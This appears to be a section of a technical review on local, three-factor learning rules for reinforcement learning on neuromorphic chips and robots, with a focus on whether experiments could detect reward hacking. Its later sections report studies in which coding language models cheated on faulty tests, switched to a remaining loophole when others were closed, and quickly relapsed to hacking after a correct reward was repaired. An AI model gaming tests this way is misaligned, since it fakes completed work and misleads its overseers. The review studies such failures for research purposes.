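A synapse on a neuromorphic chip can usually read only nearby memory. This suits a three-factor rule, which needs a local trace and a broadcast signal, better than backpropagation, which needs the weights of later layers. Intel's Loihi and Loihi 2 chips have built-in support for three-factor learning, according to *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), while the SpiNNaker chips run learning rules as software. But Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *All On-Board*, cite a version of backpropagation that runs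 entirely on Loihi.

Nesbit and colleagues ran a complete reinforcement-learning loop on the Loihi 2 chip for CartPole, a task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The chip simulated the cart and stored the predicted future reward of each action in 144 weights. At the best training length, 36 percent of the agents trained on the chip solved the task, compared with 62 percent of those trained on a laptop processor. Nesbit and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the chip's lower numerical precision. Each action during training used about 105 microjoules on the chip's board and 7,024 on the laptop processor.

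Both platforms ran the same algorithm, so the experiment compares hardware, not learning rules. The agents were rewarded in training for keeping the pole up, and the final score counted the time steps for which it stayed up. However, the on-chip agents trained with simplified physics and were tested in the standard simulator. An agent that exploited errors in the simplified physics should score well on the chip and badly in the standard simulator, so comparing the two scores would be an easy check for such exploits.

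### Pong and air hockey

Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, used R-STDP to teach an analog chip a simplified version of Pong. The chip had 32 neurons, one for each column of the playing field. The ball's position determined which input sent spikes, and the paddle moved towards the column of the neuron that fired most. The reward was 1 for choosing the ball's exact column, 0.3 less for each column of error, and zero beyond three columns. The chip stored a separate average reward for each ball position, as R-STDP requires when it learns several tasks at once.

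The chip's exploration came from random variation in its analog circuits. A software simulation stayed at chance level without noise but learned once the researchers added it. After 50,000 iterations, which took about 25 seconds, the chip's average reward was 0.79. It aimed well enough to catch the ball in 93 percent of the columns.

Wunderlich and colleagues calculated the 93 percent figure by counting the columns where the latest reward was above zero, so it is not independent of the reward. The reward measured aim rather than returned balls. This difference probably mattered little because the paddle moved twice as fast as the ball. With a slow paddle, a network could earn the full reward for aiming at the ball's current column and still arrive too late. Researchers could turn this into a simple experiment with a misspecified reward by slowing the paddle, letting the network see the ball's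 direction so that it could learn to aim ahead, and measuring performance by returned balls.

Ambrosini, Blakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Training slow silicon neurons to control extremely fast robots*, moved on to air hockey. A real chip with 1,020 neurons controlled a simulated robot arm by choosing between two preset movements. The connections on the chip were random and fixed, and a computer trained the output weights with a rule based on e-prop. The reward at each time step was

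- +20 if the puck was more than 1.5 metres from the robot and moving forward faster than 0.1 metres per second, which counted as success and ended the episode;
- 0.2 times the puck's forward speed if the robot's mallet was within 8 centimetres of it;
- −0.1 otherwise.

The robot succeeded in 96 to 98 percent of episodes when the puck's speed varied, with or without a varied starting position.

The middle term could be exploited. At 50 steps per second, staying beside the puck as it moves forward earns 10 per metre. An agent could push the puck forward, let it drift back out of reach at a penalty of only 0.1 per step, and repeat this without ever completing the task, much like the boat that circled in the CoastRunners lagoon. Two preset movements probably do not allow this, and the success rate would have revealed it, since success depends only on the first term. A fault in the first term,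 such as rewarding shots that would never score a goal, would not show up in the success rate.

This experiment cannot distinguish e-prop from backpropagation because only the output weights changed during training, and backpropagation would calculate the same updates for them from the same discounted reward.

### Adjusting a network first trained by backpropagation

A designer can also train a network by backpropagation and later adjust it with a local rule. Akl, Sandamirskaya and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Fine-tuning Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with r-STDP for Domain Adaptation*, using spiking networks that had learned CartPole and Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm swings itself up to a target height. They changed the physics, for example by making the pole longer, and then applied R-STDP to the connections between the two hidden layers.

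| Task and change | Score before R-STDP | Score after R-STDP |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, moderate | 5.5% below the original | 0.4% below |
| CartPole, extreme | 19.3% below | 2.1% below |
| Acrobot, moderate | 5.3% below | Above the original |
| Acrobot, extreme | 11.4% below | Above the original |

The Acrobot scores could exceed the original because some changes, such as shorter links, made the task easier.

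The third factor in this experiment was not a reward to maximise. For CartPole it was

1 − (steps balanced / 200)

so an episode of 50 steps gave 0.75 and one of 190 steps gave 0.05. The signal was never negative. It made large changes after failures and small ones after successes, but it contained no information about which direction would help. Akl and colleagues supplied that information in another way. After each of 250 episodes they tested the new weights in 100 simulated environments, and they kept the version with the highest score.

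The improvement therefore came partly from selection, and the final scores may be too high because the weights were selected and tested on the same 100 environments. The selection score can also act as a second proxy reward. If that score is misspecified, the experimenter could select an exploit that the local rule produced by chance rather than by optimizing for it.

### Comparisons with backpropagation

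Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-optimizing learning using stochastic release plasticity*, compared a local rule with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the backpropagation method behind the CoinRun agents. In their rule, RSRP, each synapse either transmits or fails for a whole episode. It transmits with probability ρ, which changes by

Δρ = η · average of (θ − ρ) · R

where θ is 1 if the synapse transmitted and 0 if it failed, and R is based on the episode's total reward. Each update averaged over 10,240 random versions of the network. No neural activity appears in the formula, so RSRP is closer to evolution strategies than to a three-factor rule.

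These are the average final rewards over five runs, with standard deviations. In the Humanoid task, the agent controls a simulated body with 17 joint movements.

| Method | CartPole | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| R-STDP | 109 ± 46 | Not reported |
| Evolution strategies | 500 ± 0 | 12,332 ± 1,944 |
| PPO | 440 ± 119 | 12,725 ± 1,852 |
| RSRP | 500 ± 0 | 14,034 ± 360 |

RSRP needed about eight times as many simulated steps as PPO on Humanoid, and the two methods trained different kinds of network. How the reward was processed had a larger effect than the choice between RSRP and PPO. Sun and colleagues replaced each reward with its rank among the 10,240 versions. When they only subtracted the average, RSRP's final reward on Humanoid fell to 6,534.

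Ranking rewards should also slow the spread of rare exploits with enormous rewards, though it would not stop them. If one version finds a bug worth a million points, its raw reward would dominate the update, but its rank would count for hardly more than that of the best ordinary version. Sun and colleagues did not test this, and a backpropagation learner could rank its rewards too.

A high total reward on Humanoid could come from normal walking or from a strange gait that the reward happened to favour, so the total does not show how the body moved.

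In *TeDFA-δ*, Overwiening, Kumar and Sompolinsky (2025) trained a spiking network by direct feedback alignment, with a temporal-difference error as the learning signal. The network learned CartPole about ten times as fast as an ordinary network trained by backpropagation, and reached a nearly perfect score after 1,500 episodes. On Acrobot it also learned faster, but its final performance was about the same.

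Overwiening and colleagues attribute this result to the spiking neurons rather than to the local rule, because the neurons add up their inputs over time and carry a trace of earlier states. The network did worse when they removed this memory by resetting the neurons after every step. The difference was clearest in a task with ten options whose rewards changed every 1,000 trials. The full network adapted to each change, while the version without memory did about as well as the backpropagation network, which struggled to relearn. A designer who corrected a wrong reward might see the same difference in recovery and wrongly credit the local rule. The experiments lack a control for this, a spiking network with the same memory trained by backpropagation.

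The November 2026 humanoid study is more useful because Atwi and colleagues measured velocity error as well as survival. The e-prop network's survival matched that of the expert controller it had copied, but velocity error under both e-prop and BPTT was about eight times the expert's 0.09 metres per second.

This was a failure of imitation, not reward hacking. The local rule explains neither this failure nor the falls on the real robot, which also happened under BPTT. Atwi and colleagues attribute the falls to the imitation training, which lacked the random friction, extra weight and pushes used to train the expert. The expert walked stably on the same robot.

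| Study | Rule | How it scored the goal | Odd behaviour reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wunderlich and colleagues | R-STDP | From the training reward | None |
| Nesbit and colleagues | Q-learning with local updates | By the events that earned reward | None |
| Ambrosini and colleagues | e-prop for output weights | By the main reward event, without the smaller terms | None |
| Akl and colleagues | R-STDP after backpropagation | By the standard task reward, which also selected the weights | None |
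| Sun and colleagues | RSRP | By total reward | None |
| Overwiening and colleagues | Feedback alignment | By total reward | None |
| Atwi and colleagues | R-STDP, e-prop and BPTT | By velocity error as well as survival | Balancing without following commands |

An entry of "none" in this table is weak evidence that no reward hacking occurred. An experiment cannot show whether reward hacking occurred unless it scores the true goal separately. The air hockey study could have detected only an exploit of the smaller reward terms. These tasks were also simple enough that the reward and the goal may have been almost the same.

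### Learning that continues during use

Most robots stop learning before deployment, so their networks acquire any exploits during training, when the designer has a chance to find them. A network that keeps learning after deployment can pass every test and then acquire an exploit, for example because a reward sensor fails.

*From Rebound to Remedy* reports that language models that had cheated on coding tests were more likely to return to cheating when honest solutions earned little reward. The researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and cheating returned sooner when the limit was lower. With easier problems and no limit, one of the two models never returned to cheating. By analogy, a robot with a working sensor might turn to an exploit because a worn motor makes its proper job harder. If the job used to earn 0.6 and now earns 0.4, an exploit worth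 0.5 becomes the better choice even though nobody has changed the reward.

Continued learning also has benefits. Wunderlich and colleagues randomly reassigned the neurons in a trained Pong network, so they no longer matched their weights. The average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.37, then recovered to 0.67 after another 50,000 iterations of R-STDP.

Designs for learning during use differ in how they would respond to a late fault:

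- **Fading plasticity.** Schmidgall and Hays (2023), in *Synaptic Motor Adaptation*, simulated a four-legged robot whose weights keep changing by a three-factor rule. A trained network produces the third factor from sensor data, so no reward is involved during use. The weights became unstable over long periods until Schmidgall and Hays multiplied each change by exp(1/t) − 1, where t is time. This is about 0.1 at t = 10 and 0.001 at t = 1,000. A fault that appears late would do little damage, but a late correction would do equally little good.
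- **Regular resets.** The robot in *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) adapts during each trial but begins the next one with its original weights. A reset would erase a newly learned exploit along with any useful learning.
- **Hebbian change.** In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026), weights keep changing with the joint activity of the neurons they connect, and normalization keeps them in check. If no reward enters these updates, a faulty reward cannot corrupt them and a repaired one cannot correct them.

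These are predictions from the designs. The simulations tested adaptation to the environment, not to a broken reward.

### Exploits that return after a repair

A correct reward can suppress an exploit without removing the learner's knowledge of it. The best evidence comes from language models trained by backpropagation. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a 14-billion-parameter model was trained to write code, with a reward based on tests that had three loopholes. Besides counting hacks, the researchers measured something like a readiness to hack. They showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the faulty tests but failed the real task. The readiness score was the share of these solutions for which the model could recognize that the solution was wrong, predict that the tests would accept it and explain the loophole.

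At step 180, when 40 percent of the model's solutions were hacks, the researchers switched to a correct reward. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent, but the readiness score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty reward. Hacking then reached a sustained rate of 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training.

Closing the loopholes did not lower the readiness score much either. When the researchers closed two of the three, the model exploited the third instead. Only a random reward reduced the score substantially, from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps, but it is hardly a practical remedy because it would not reinforce the intended behaviour either.

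The readiness score partly measures what a model has learned about a loophole, and a correct reward does not penalize the model for retaining that knowledge. But the score also predicted later hacking that a designer would miss by watching only the hacking rate. Among models that were hacking less than 5 percent of the time, those with high scores hacked 37 percent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those with low scores.

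A simple three-factor learner could also relapse quickly, for a more basic reason. In this example, the single unit from earlier has a learning rate of 0.1 and initially chooses the exploit 0.1 percent of the time. A fault then makes the exploit give a reward of 1.0, while the intended action gives 0.6. After the repair, the exploit gives 0.

| Stage | Use of the exploit | Choices needed on average |
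|---|---|---|
| The fault appears | 0.1% → 50% | 25,300 |
| The fault continues | 50% → 99% | 2,700 |
| The designer repairs the reward | 99% → 1% | 3,600 |
| The fault returns | 1% → 50% | 2,700 |

The exploit returns about nine times as fast as it first appeared, because its share of choices is still 1 percent, ten times the original 0.1 percent. Bringing the share back to 0.1 percent would remove the difference, but would take about 18,700 choices after the repair instead of 3,600. The speed of the return depends only on how often the unit currently uses the exploit, and backpropagation would give the unit the same updates.

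R-STDP could leave a robot ready to relearn an exploit that no longer shows in its behaviour. In the Pong network, learning pushed the weights for unrewarded actions below the level at which the neuron fired. Once a neuron stops firing, its synapses have no trace, so their weights should stop changing. Suppose a weight starts at 10, a neuron needs 20 to fire, and a faulty reward raises the weight to 40. A repaired reward would lower the weight to just under 20 and leave it there. The exploit would disappear, but a little noise could make the neuron fire again, and if the fault had returned, it would strengthen the weight at once. A pull towards a resting state in the absence of reward, as in the model by Kerr and colleagues, might remove the remaining weight.

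Backpropagation can have a similar limitation, because many artificial neurons also pass on no gradient while inactive. A robot or chip that keeps learning by a local rule should therefore show late exploits and possibly relapses, but not necessarily worse ones than if it kept learning by backpropagation. No experiment found as of December 2026 had misspecified, corrected and then again misspecified the reward of a robot or chip trained by a local rule.

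The Pong chip would be convenient for this test. An experimenter could spend 50,000 iterations rewarding the network for aiming five columns to one side of the ball, then restore the correct reward, and later reintroduce the faulty one. Recording the weights as well as the aim would show whether the network had unlearned the exploit or had only stopped showing it. Each stage would take about 25 seconds, so the experimenter could repeat the test hundreds of times in a day. The experimenter could also train a network of the same size by backpropagation for comparison.
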